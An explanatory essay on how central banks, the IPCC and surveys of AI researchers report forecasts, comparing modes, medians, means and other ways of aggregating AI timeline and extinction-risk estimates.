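Central banks have published ranges around their headline forecasts for about thirty years. The Bank of England's fan chart shows past inflation as a line, with bands of colour spreading out from its end to show where inflation might go over the next three years. The Bank's headline number, at the centre of the fan, is a mode. The US Federal Reserve's headline numbers are medians, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a "best estimate".

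### A fan built around the mode

The Bank's fan chart uses a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve, with standard deviation σ1, to the right half of another, with standard deviation σ2. The halves meet at the mode, m, where they have the same height. Their areas are therefore proportional to their standard deviations, and the chance of an outcome below the mode is σ1/(σ1 + σ2).

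In a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Outcomes below the mode are therefore √(2/π)σ1 below it on average, and outcomes above it are √(2/π)σ2 above it. Weighting these distances by the probability of each side gives

mean = m + √(2/π) × (σ2² − σ1²)/(σ1 + σ2) = m + √(2/π)(σ2 − σ1).

Suppose the mode for inflation in two years' time is 2%, with σ1 = 1 and σ2 = 1.5 percentage points. σ2 is larger because an energy shock could push prices up a long way. The mean is 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4%. The chance of inflation below 2% is 1/2.5, or 40%, so the median is above 2%. The chance of inflation above (2 + 1.5z)% is 1.2 × (1 − Φ(z)), which falls to one half when z = 0.21, so the median is 2.3%.

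The Bank's target is also 2%, so a reader who takes the headline as the expected value would conclude that the Bank expects to hit its target, with equal risks on either side. The same forecast gives a 60% chance of overshooting. A pension fund that pays out £1 billion a year and raises payments with inflation would set aside £20 million for the increase if it relied on the headline, but the expected cost is £24 million.

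The Bank also published mean forecasts, but they got little attention. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he reports that the public, the media and the markets usually pay most attention to the modal forecast. He thought only a few observers might object if the Bank stopped publishing the means.

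The forecasts also mixed means and modes. The Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices. As Bernanke points out, market prices reflect a mean, leaving aside any extra return investors want for taking risk, while the inflation forecast was a mode. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, argues that the extra return made matters worse by pushing the assumed path above the interest rates that market participants thought most likely. With rates that high, inflation should have fallen below 2%, so the Bank had to assume extra demand to keep its inflation forecast near the target. That demand never arrived, and between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank repeatedly had to revise the forecast down.

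An AI modeller can make the same mistake. Suppose investment in AI chips has a median forecast of $1 trillion and a mean of $1.65 trillion. A timeline model that uses the mean as its central input will give earlier dates than one that uses the median, even if both modellers call their results medians.

### The Federal Reserve's middle dot

The Federal Reserve's medians, by contrast, summarize the projections of different people. Each participant in its rate-setting meetings anonymously projects the interest rate for up to three years ahead and for the long run. Bernanke explains that participants give the rate they consider appropriate, which may not be the one they expect the committee to choose. A chart known as the dot plot shows one dot per person, and the headline is the middle dot.

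That median is taken across policymakers, not across the outcomes that one policymaker considers possible. Suppose five policymakers all think 4% is the most likely rate, but each also sees a 30% chance that a price shock will require 6%. All five dots are at 4%, and so is the median. The chart shows no spread, even though each policymaker is uncertain and has a mean forecast of 4.6%.

Medians for different quantities may not fit together either. Suppose three policymakers forecast inflation of 2%, 2.5% and 3%, and want interest rates of 3%, 4.5% and 4% respectively. The medians are 2.5% inflation and a 4% interest rate, but no policymaker chose that combination. A table of median dates for several AI milestones can mislead in the same way if readers subtract one date from another to work out the gap a group of forecasters expects.

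### Bernanke's case for dropping the fan

Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England drop both its fan charts and its mean forecasts. The Bank based the width of the fan on its forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. Its Monetary Policy Committee then used its judgement to adjust the width and skew. Bernanke attended the committee's meetings and concluded that these adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and gave a false sense of precision.

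This especially affects the mean. If the committee in the earlier example raised σ2 from 1.5 to 2, the mean would rise from 2.4% to 2.8% while the headline stayed at 2%. Anyone planning around the mean would be relying on an adjustment that nobody could check.

Bernanke also objected that the committee adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically accounting for the links between them. Consistent fans would require hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty. He wanted the Bank to replace the charts with its record of past errors, a discussion of the main risks and some alternative scenarios.

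Most of this doesn't apply to an AI model that already runs 10,000 simulations. Its skew comes from the equations and inputs, and results from the same run are consistent with each other. But the input distributions still reflect the modeller's judgement. A modeller who widens the upper end of one input because it "feels too narrow" is doing what the committee did, but earlier in the calculation, where fewer readers will notice.

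Millard (2026), a paper from the British research institute NIESR, accepts part of Bernanke's argument. It finds that NIESR's own fan charts had some problems matching its past errors, but concludes that fans based on past errors are still useful. Forecasters can widen or narrow them using surveys of how uncertain people are. The paper finds no convincing way to decide how far a fan should lean to one side.

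A forecaster who follows this advice and draws a symmetric fan does not have to choose between the mode, median and mean. But a symmetric fan is a poor solution when the risks are plainly lopsided, as they were in 2026.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The European Central Bank left the uncertainty bands off its growth chart in March 2026, soon after a war in the Middle East had disrupted oil and gas supplies. ECB (2026) explains that the bank normally calculates the bands from past forecast errors, which would not have been a reliable guide to the uncertainty at that time. The bank kept its baseline forecast and added two scenarios with higher energy prices.

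| ECB projection, March 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Adverse scenario | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Severe scenario | 4.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Readers can't treat these rows as percentiles. In the adverse scenario, inflation is above the baseline in 2026 but below it in 2028, because energy prices fall back quickly. Readers also can't calculate a mean, because the ECB gave the scenarios no probabilities. The mean for 2027 would be 2.3% if the three rows had weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, but 2.7% with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%.

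The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) had a baseline and three scenarios, again without probabilities. Projected inflation for 2027 was 2.3% in the baseline and ranged from 1.8% to 5.3% across the scenarios.

The Bank of England went further in its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which set out three scenarios and no central forecast. According to Taylor, the only other time in recent memory that the Bank had gone without a central forecast was May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. That scenario was still the committee's best guess, but none of the three April scenarios was.

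In Scenario A, the mildest, energy prices follow the path implied by futures markets, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks a little above 3.5% (Reuters, 2026). Scenario B has a more persistent energy shock. Scenario C has a severe energy shock and stronger second-round effects, meaning that wages and other prices rise in response.

Taylor says that staff used energy option prices to place Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile. That is a percentile for energy prices, not inflation. If strong second-round effects have a 20% chance whatever happens to energy prices, the chance of both an energy shock at least that large and strong second-round effects is 1%. If a shock that large always causes strong second-round effects, the chance of both is 5%.

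The three scenarios also vary both the size of the energy shock and the behaviour of wages and prices, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes to the difference between them. Taylor adds the other six combinations. Across all nine, the energy shock explains most of the difference in the first year, and wages and prices matter mainly in the second and third. An AI modeller who publishes a "fast" scenario with both more chips and quicker research should also publish the other combinations, because a reader may accept one assumption and reject the other.

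### Taylor's defence of a central forecast

In his speech in June, Taylor argued that scenarios can't replace a central forecast. Staff build each scenario by changing something in a baseline, so a faulty baseline makes all the scenarios faulty. Scenarios also don't include the probability of each outcome. If a central bank doesn't give a central view, he warned, markets and commentators will supply their own. He also relayed former committee member Charles Goodhart's concern that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the forecast.

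Taylor also defends the fan chart. He thinks its reputation suffered because the Bank sometimes got the centre and the skew wrong, and because it had no separate way to discuss extreme events. Removing the chart could make the forecast look more precise than it is.

Staff need a baseline to build scenarios, but Taylor accepts that the Bank may choose not to publish it. The stronger argument for publishing is about what readers will do without a baseline. It applies to AI forecasts too, since a journalist given three scenarios for the arrival of AGI will probably print the middle date, or the earliest.

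The Bank of England soon returned to a central forecast. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July has a central projection, described as a "reasonable baseline", and two scenarios. Scotiabank (2026) reports that the projection had inflation at 3.2% at the end of 2026 and 2.1% at the end of 2027. The Bank now describes the skew in words. In its July policy statement, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), the committee says that the risks to inflation are "tilted to the upside". Readers can infer that the mean is probably above the projection, but not whether it is 0.1 or 1 percentage point above.

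Bell, Chavaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, find that central banks increasingly use scenarios to complement fan charts and verbal discussions of risk. Millard (2026), in *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, similarly recommends scenarios for specific risks that have a story behind them and fan charts for general uncertainty.

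A "baseline" can be a weaker claim than a mode, because it may summarise only some of the possible futures. The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described its central projection as the likely course of the economy if neither of two main risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialised to a meaningful degree.

AI Futures Project's medians also assume that nobody slows AI development by much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments halt development for many years before a milestone arrives. The overall median is then the date by which 50% of all futures have reached the milestone, which is the 71st percentile (50/70) of the futures without a halt. In the small coding model, with the made-up spread for the doubling time, this moves the median from May 2028 to about May 2029. Readers who think a halt is possible can make this correction only if the modeller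 states the assumption and publishes more than one percentile.

### Testing fan charts on the public

Taylor cites an experiment that tested whether fan charts help readers. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) first showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Each person saw five forecasts in different formats. The formats included a single line, a fan chart, a plain range, a dot plot, a box plot and a "speedometer" (a dial marked with probabilities).

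About 80% of the public could find the most likely value in any format. Accuracy varied much more by format when they were asked how likely inflation was to fall within a given range. About 50% answered correctly with a fan chart, compared with 42% with a box plot or a speedometer and 17% with a plain range. A single line and a dot plot don't contain this information, but more than three-quarters of the public gave a probability anyway. Half of those who saw a single line thought it showed little uncertainty.

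McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts performed best overall. The speedometer had slightly better combined accuracy scores with the public, but people found it the hardest format to understand.

The second experiment tracked people's beliefs before and after a forecast went wrong. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and gave their own forecasts for the next three years. They then saw the central bank's new forecast, either as a single line or as a fan covering 70% or 90% of outcomes. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and then saw an updated forecast. They could revise their own forecasts at each stage and earned more money for accurate ones. The paper reports 1,600 participants, but each person did the experiment twice and the analysis has 1,598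 observations, which suggests about 800 people.

The table shows how many answers for the third year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast.

| Stage | Share within 0.5 points |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the central bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After the forecast missed | 65% |
| After the updated forecast | 84% |

People who saw a fan were initially about 0.03 percentage points further from the best forecast than people who saw a line. After a miss that took inflation away from the central bank's longer-term forecast, they were 0.05 points closer. The advantage was 0.12 points if that miss was large, and 0.25 points if it was large and upward. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to insurance, because it leaves people slightly further from the best forecast at the start but closer to it when the forecaster is badly wrong.

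They put the benefit of the fan chart at about five times its drawback, but that figure counts only the benefit after the worst kind of miss. Across all misses, the fan chart's advantage was only 0.01 points and not statistically significant, because it did not help people whose miss brought inflation closer to the longer-term forecast. By the final stage, the groups did not differ significantly. The case for the fan chart therefore depends on how often large upward misses happen and how much harm they do.

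Participants also had to give a range that would "almost certainly" include the true value. Between 65% and 75% of them gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, although a range of that width covered only the middle half of past inflation. The 90% fan widened participants' ranges by about 0.12 points on average, while the 70% fan had no significant effect at the same stage. This is some reason to print a 90% range rather than a 70% range beside an AI forecast, though most readers will probably still be overconfident.

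None of this shows which headline statistic a modeller should use. The central line was the most likely outcome in every format, and McMahon and colleagues didn't compare it with a mean or a median. They also didn't test scenarios, which several central banks now rely on.

### The IPCC's calibrated words

The IPCC assigns fixed probability ranges to ordinary words. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good and how consistent the evidence is.

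Each of these words covers a range of probabilities, so a "likely" outcome could have a probability of 70% or 95%. The words can also make a risk sound easier to ignore than it is. On the IPCC's scale, a milestone is "very unlikely" to arrive by the 10th percentile of its arrival date. An official who saw only the words would probably plan for a later date, even in an agency that should be ready by the 10th percentile. An AI modeller who borrows the scale should print the percentage beside the word.

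The separate scale for confidence seems more useful to borrow. An AI model might estimate a 5% chance of a loss above $50 million from thousands of past frauds or from two experts' guesses. The expected loss could be identical, but in the second case the modeller has much more reason to run the tail checks, and readers have more reason to expect the figure to change.

### Climate sensitivity with and without a best estimate

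Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C but no best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

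When the IPCC left out the central number in 2013, it was honest about the disagreement and still gave readers a range. But anyone who needed a single number had to come up with their own. The midpoint of 1.5°C and 4.5°C is 3°C, or 2.6°C on a logarithmic scale. Taylor worries about this gap, although it did less damage here because the range limited the guesses.

The term "best estimate" doesn't specify a statistic, and readers can't tell from the 2021 figures which one the IPCC used. A lognormal distribution with its 5th and 95th percentiles at 2°C and 5°C has a mode of 2.9°C, a median of 3.2°C and a mean of 3.3°C, all of which round to 3°C. The lognormal is a reasonable match because its middle 66% runs from 2.4°C to 4.1°C, close to the published likely range. The skew is so small that the IPCC can leave the term undefined without misleading anyone by much, but an AI modeller with a very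 skewed forecast can't, because the three statistics would differ widely.

Even for climate sensitivity, a single central value is a poor input for calculating damage. If damage rises with the square of warming, the lognormal above gives average damage about 30% higher than the damage at 3°C. Using the mean sensitivity instead of the best estimate would close only part of this gap, because the very warm outcomes raise damage more than the mild ones lower it. An economist needs to average the damage over the whole distribution.

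The IPCC also had only medium confidence in the top of its range, 5°C, because the evidence could not rule out higher values. It had high confidence in the other limits. This difference matters most to anyone worried about the extreme outcomes in Weitzman's argument. AI modellers could likewise state their confidence in each percentile. The 10th percentile of an arrival date may come from current trends, while the 90th depends on guesses about what happens if those trends stop.

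### Where a long record is a poor guide

A central bank can base its fan chart on past errors because it makes the same kind of forecast every quarter and soon finds out what happened. AI forecasters can do this for quantities they forecast often, such as a company's revenue next year or the time horizon of the next model, but not for a one-off event such as the automation of AI research. The ECB stopped trusting a long record of forecast errors when a war disrupted energy markets, and automated AI research would be a much larger break with the past.

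Reporting the mode as the headline number is also less risky for inflation than for AI losses. In the inflation example, the mean is 0.4 percentage points above the mode, a difference that a pension fund would notice but most households wouldn't. In the fraud forecast with s = 2, the mean is about 400 times the mode.

Unlike AI forecasters, central banks have a reason to stress one number. If people believe that inflation will return to 2%, they ask for smaller pay rises and set lower prices, which helps bring it there. If it doesn't return to 2%, the bank can change interest rates, so the forecast is partly a statement of what the bank intends to achieve. McMahon and colleagues therefore count it as a success when people stay close to the best forecast. A forecaster who gives a median date for AGI has no similar way to bring events back in line with the forecast, so they gain less from getting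 everyone to believe in that date and more from telling them how wrong it could be.

The IPCC was able to give a best estimate again in 2021 because evidence from physics, temperature records and the distant past agreed more closely than before. These sources can all be wrong, but mostly for different reasons. The recent AI timeline estimates that rely on METR's figure aren't independent in this way, so their agreement doesn't justify a narrow range.

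## Summarising many forecasters: the mean or the median across people

The Federal Reserve's headline interest-rate projection is the median across policymakers, each of whom gives a single number. Surveys of AI experts often ask each person for several points on a probability distribution, so the organisers must choose both a statistic to take from each person's distribution and a way to combine the answers across people. Both can be medians, which makes them easy to confuse.

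In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that an AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Each expert's forecast has a year by which the chance reaches 50%, and 2030 is the median of those years across the experts. The median is 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 2037 among members of the public.

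Ada, Ben and Cleo are invented forecasters who disagree about when a milestone will arrive. Ada thinks it will arrive within 10 years, Ben within 20 and Cleo within 1,000, and each thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that period.

| Years until the chance reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Cleo | 100 | 500 | 900 |

As with a single person's forecast, which column to use depends on the consequences of errors. How to combine the rows depends on the forecasters, such as whether Cleo knows something the others don't.

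Some questions involve only the second choice. If a survey asks for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, each person's answer is already a single number, so "mean" and "median" can only refer to the mean or median across respondents.

### How a few answers produce a mean of 1,310 years

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others were about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

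Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of each milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski's reanalysis includes their raw answers.

| Milestone | Chance | Mean (years) | Median (years) | 85th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% | 41 | 5 | 20 |
| Every task | 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 50 |
| Every task | 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Every occupation | 10% | 508,000 | 40 | 100 |
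| Every occupation | 50% | 784,000 | 70 | 200 |
| Every occupation | 90% | 1,010,000 | 100 | 500 |

AI Impacts counted 1,714 responses to the question about tasks, so roughly 857 people answered in years. If their mean for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, their answers add up to about 1.1 million years. About 85% of them said 50 years or less, so almost all of that total came from the other 15%. A single answer of 1.1 million years would be enough to produce it. Anyone who thought the milestone would never arrive still had to enter a number, and the mean depends heavily on whether they entered a thousand or a million.

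The other half of the respondents gave the probability of each milestone within a fixed number of years. A probability can't be more than 100%, so one person among 857 can move the average by at most 0.12 percentage points. The mean probability that machines could do every task within 20 years was 34.7%, and the median was 30%.

The way the survey asked the question still made a large difference, which neither the mean nor the median removes. The median time to a 50% chance was 20 years among people who answered in years, while the median chance didn't reach 50% until 40 years among those who answered in probabilities.

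### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

To combine the two halves, AI Impacts first turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the chance of arrival by each year. It used a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with only two adjustable settings, so it can't always pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that some of the curves fit poorly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He refitted the answers with more flexible curves that match all three points, and the combined result hardly changed.

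The method of combining the curves matters much more. An analyst can choose a year and combine the probabilities people give for it, or choose a probability and combine the years in which people's curves reach it. Adamczewski calls these vertical and horizontal aggregation, after the directions on the chart.

Ada, Ben and Cleo put the chance of arrival within 5 years at 50%, 25% and 0.5%, which average 25.2%. Averaging their chances in the same way for every year gives the first row below. The second row averages the years in each column of the earlier table.

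| Years until the chance reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 2.0 | 9.9 | 700 |
| Average of the years | 34 | 172 | 309 |
| Median, in either direction | 2 | 10 | 18 |

Averaging the probabilities is the same as picking one of the three people at random and then drawing a date from that person's forecast. Cleo gets a third of the weight, which delays the 90% date to 700 years but has little effect on the early dates. If the analyst averages the years instead, Cleo's answers largely determine the result in every column. Adamczewski rejects this method for the survey because a few huge answers would push the date for almost any probability of the milestone impossibly far into the future.

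You get the same curve whether you take the median of people's probabilities for each year or the median of their dates for each probability. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but hadn't written down a proof. For an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily, the proof is short. The median probability for a year is at least 50% exactly when more than half the people give at least 50% for that year. Those are the people whose 50% dates fall in that year or earlier, so this is also exactly when the median 50% date falls in that year or earlier. The same argument works for any other probability.

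With an even number of people, taking the median of their probabilities and taking the median of their years can give different 50% dates, because the usual median is the midpoint of the two middle answers. For Ada and Cleo alone, combining probabilities gives a 50% date of 9.9 years, and combining years gives 252.5 years. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually so close that this doesn't matter.

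AI Impacts averages the forecasters' probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) did this for the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and found a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation within 122 years. In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the latest survey, from December 2024, they were 2042 and 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

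### Why the median curve is more confident

Adamczewski combines the curves with the median instead. He compared the median curve with the curve from averaging the probabilities, for both milestones and for four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. In every case the median curve started lower and finished higher than the average curve, so it put more of the probability into a shorter period.

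The raw answers about occupations show how the early part of this gap arises. The mean chance that machines could do every occupation within 10 years was 6%, but the median was zero. Within 20 years, the figures were 12.3% and 2%. Most people thought early automation was almost impossible, but a minority thought it was fairly likely, which raised the mean. A government that would start preparing at a 5% chance within 10 years would act if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

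For later dates the skew reverses. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a minority's are still low enough to pull down the mean. In between, around 2080 and 2100, one large group is near zero and another is near 100%.

A median can be very unstable when forecasters split into two nearly equal groups with very different views. Suppose 51 people give a 5% chance and 50 give 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 49.6%. If one person moves from the first group to the second, the median jumps to 95% and the mean rises to 50.4%.

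Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give a milder example. They surveyed people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. The 89 people who answered before and after the talk chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a rise of 20 points between the midpoints. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people didn't change their answer.

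Adamczewski's recommended curve also gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations, which AI Impacts reports separately. The table compares it with his reconstruction of the AI Impacts curves for 2023. The reconstructed date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation, 2110, is slightly earlier than the published one.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
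|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row covers 55 years, compared with 79 for tasks and 792 for occupations. Part of that difference could come from merging the questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the median.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, although he thinks the choice has a large effect on the numbers. He chose the median because it gives the same curve in both directions, which is convenient but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. The median curve is narrower because it uses the same answers but gives less weight to people who disagree with the majority, so its narrowness doesn't show that the researchers know more.

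Anyone who publishes the median curve should show how far people disagreed. Adamczewski shades the range covering the middle half of respondents. His curve gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, but the middle half ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the curve gives 80%, and the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

This shading differs from the 95% confidence interval on the earlier charts, which shows how much the average curve might change with a different sample of researchers. That interval is narrow because the survey is large. A reader who mistakes it for the range of expert opinion will think researchers largely agree.

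### Extinction risk in 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 people answered this version in 2023. AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio reports the answers.

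| Survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the mean rose by about an eighth. People tend to answer questions like this with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their minds. Portfolio combines three versions of the 2024 question, and 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%. If a couple of dozen researchers had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%, but the mean would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

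The most worried respondents raise the mean above the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. The lowest three quarters of respondents therefore contribute at most (1 + 10 + 25)/4, or 9 percentage points, to the mean of 18.3%. The highest quarter contribute at least half of the mean, and their average answer is at least 37%.

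Three quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, which would be an alarming probability for extinction. Their answers vary a lot, and Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, but the disagreement hardly matters for a policy that is worthwhile at any risk above 1%. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point, that a 2% risk and a 17% risk warrant much the same response.

When a decision does depend on the exact figure, a funder who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that the company with the possibly flawed AI system should average its two possible risks. The funder might prefer the median if many of the high answers seem careless. Suppose everyone's considered answer is 10%, but a tenth of respondents misread the question and give numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The mean rises to 14%, while the median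 stays at 10%. But if the high answers come from people who have thought about the question more than the rest, using the median discards most of what they know.

Researchers can also summarise a survey by the share of people whose answers meet a threshold. In their peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. A politician can use this range to see how common serious concern is among researchers, but not to work out an expected number of deaths.

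None of these statistics corrects for who answered. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

### The geometric mean of odds

Both the median and the arithmetic mean change little when a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used to summarise simulations of AI risk, differs much more between the two pairs. For the first pair, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and the square root of their product is 0.0335, which is a probability of 3.2%. The same calculation gives 1.0% for the second pair.

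| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 5% and 10% | 5.3% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 0.1%, 5% and 10% | 5.0% | 5% | 1.8% |

With two forecasters, the median equals the arithmetic mean, which is the midpoint of their answers. Once there is a third, the median and mean can differ, and the median no longer changes when the lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.1%.

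Someone who gives 0.1% is claiming to know much more than someone who gives 1%. The combined forecast should fall a long way if that claim is based on good evidence, but not if the person is overconfident. Adamczewski therefore thinks the geometric mean is advisable only when extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value.

The geometric mean of the odds also has a theoretical advantage. When everyone learns the same new fact, it gives the same answer whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating them. Suppose two people forecast a 1% and a 10% chance of a disaster, and a test result then multiplies each person's odds by 10. Their forecasts become 9.2% and 52.6%, which combine to 25%. Updating the old combined forecast of 3.2% also gives 25%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, combining the new forecasts gives 30.9%, but updating the old combined forecast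 of 5.5% gives 36.8%.

But geometric means for separate periods don't always add up to the geometric mean for the whole. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction before 2050 and a 10% chance between 2050 and 2100, while another gives 10% and 1%. Both give a total of 11%. The arithmetic means for the two periods are 5.5% each and add up to 11%, but the geometric means are 3.2% each and add up to only 6.5%. A risk model that adds up several periods, or several separate ways for a disaster to happen, should combine people's forecasts with the arithmetic mean.

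The geometric mean does not work on AI Impacts' raw data because many respondents gave a probability of exactly zero or 100%. A single zero makes the combined probability zero, however many people disagree, and if someone else gives 100%, the result is undefined. An analyst can avoid this by raising very low answers to a minimum and lowering very high ones to a maximum, which statisticians call winsorizing, but the result then depends on the limits chosen. For one forecast of zero and one of 10%, the geometric mean is 3.2% with a minimum of 1%, 1.0% with a minimum of 0.1% and 0.3% with a minimum of 0.01%.

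Adamczewski considers limiting very high and low answers too subjective for a headline number, but he uses it to examine the arithmetic mean. In this survey, averaging the probabilities gives roughly the same curve as raising every answer below 10% to 10%, lowering every answer above 90% to 90%, and then taking the geometric mean of odds. He finds those limits extreme, since the survey asked people for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%.

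### Comparing the rules on accuracy

A combined forecast should score at least as well as its contributors do on average, and some combining rules guarantee this. Squared error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this measure, the arithmetic mean's penalty is never higher than the average of the individual penalties, because the square of an average is never higher than the average of the squares.

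The median forecast, unlike the mean, can have a larger squared-error penalty than the forecasters have on average. Suppose three people give 10%, 10% and 100%, and the event happens. Their penalties are 0.81, 0.81 and 0, which average 0.54. The median forecast of 10% has a penalty of 0.81, while the mean forecast of 40% has a penalty of 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the median does better, with a penalty of 0.01 compared with 0.16 for the mean.

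The geometric mean of odds can also do worse than the average person under squared error. Forecasts of 0.1% and 50% combine to 3.1%. If the event happens, the combined forecast gets a penalty of 0.94, compared with an average of 0.62 for the two people. Under a logarithmic penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, neither the geometric mean of odds nor the arithmetic mean ever gets a higher penalty than the people's average.

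A rule can beat the average contributor without being the best rule. A forecasting tournament can test directly which rule is best, because many people answer the same questions and the organisers learn the outcomes. They can apply each rule to the same answers and compare the scores of the combined forecasts.

The test needs many questions when the probabilities are small. If two forecasters always gave 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean would imply about five events in 100 independent questions, and the geometric mean of odds would imply one. There is no such record of resolved questions for human extinction. A rule that does well in tournaments may do badly on AI Impacts' surveys, because regular competitors see their past scores and can learn when an answer of 0.1% is too confident. Most survey respondents get no such feedback on their long-range forecasts.

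The accuracy of a combined forecast also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two people start from a 1% chance, and each sees evidence that raises it to 10%. If they saw the same evidence, the right combined forecast is 10%. If they saw independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 11, and the two together raise the chance to 55%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 10% in both cases.

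An analyst who knows that the evidence is independent should therefore depart from all three rules and give a forecast more extreme than any contributor's. That would be hard to justify for AI researchers, who mostly read the same papers and use the same systems. A thousand of them who each say 10% may be repeating the same few arguments, so their agreement is not a reason to raise the figure.

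## Comparing published AI estimates that use different statistics

AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives 2047 as the 50% date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives 2050 as the median year for AGI. These dates measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the two groups of experts nearly agree. A reader can find the differences with five checks.

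| Check | AI Impacts, 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | Machines can do every task | AGI |
| On what condition? | No assumption that it ever arrives | Assumes it arrives before 2100 |
| Which statistic within each forecast? | 50% date | 50% date |
| Which statistic across forecasters? | Average of their probabilities | Median |
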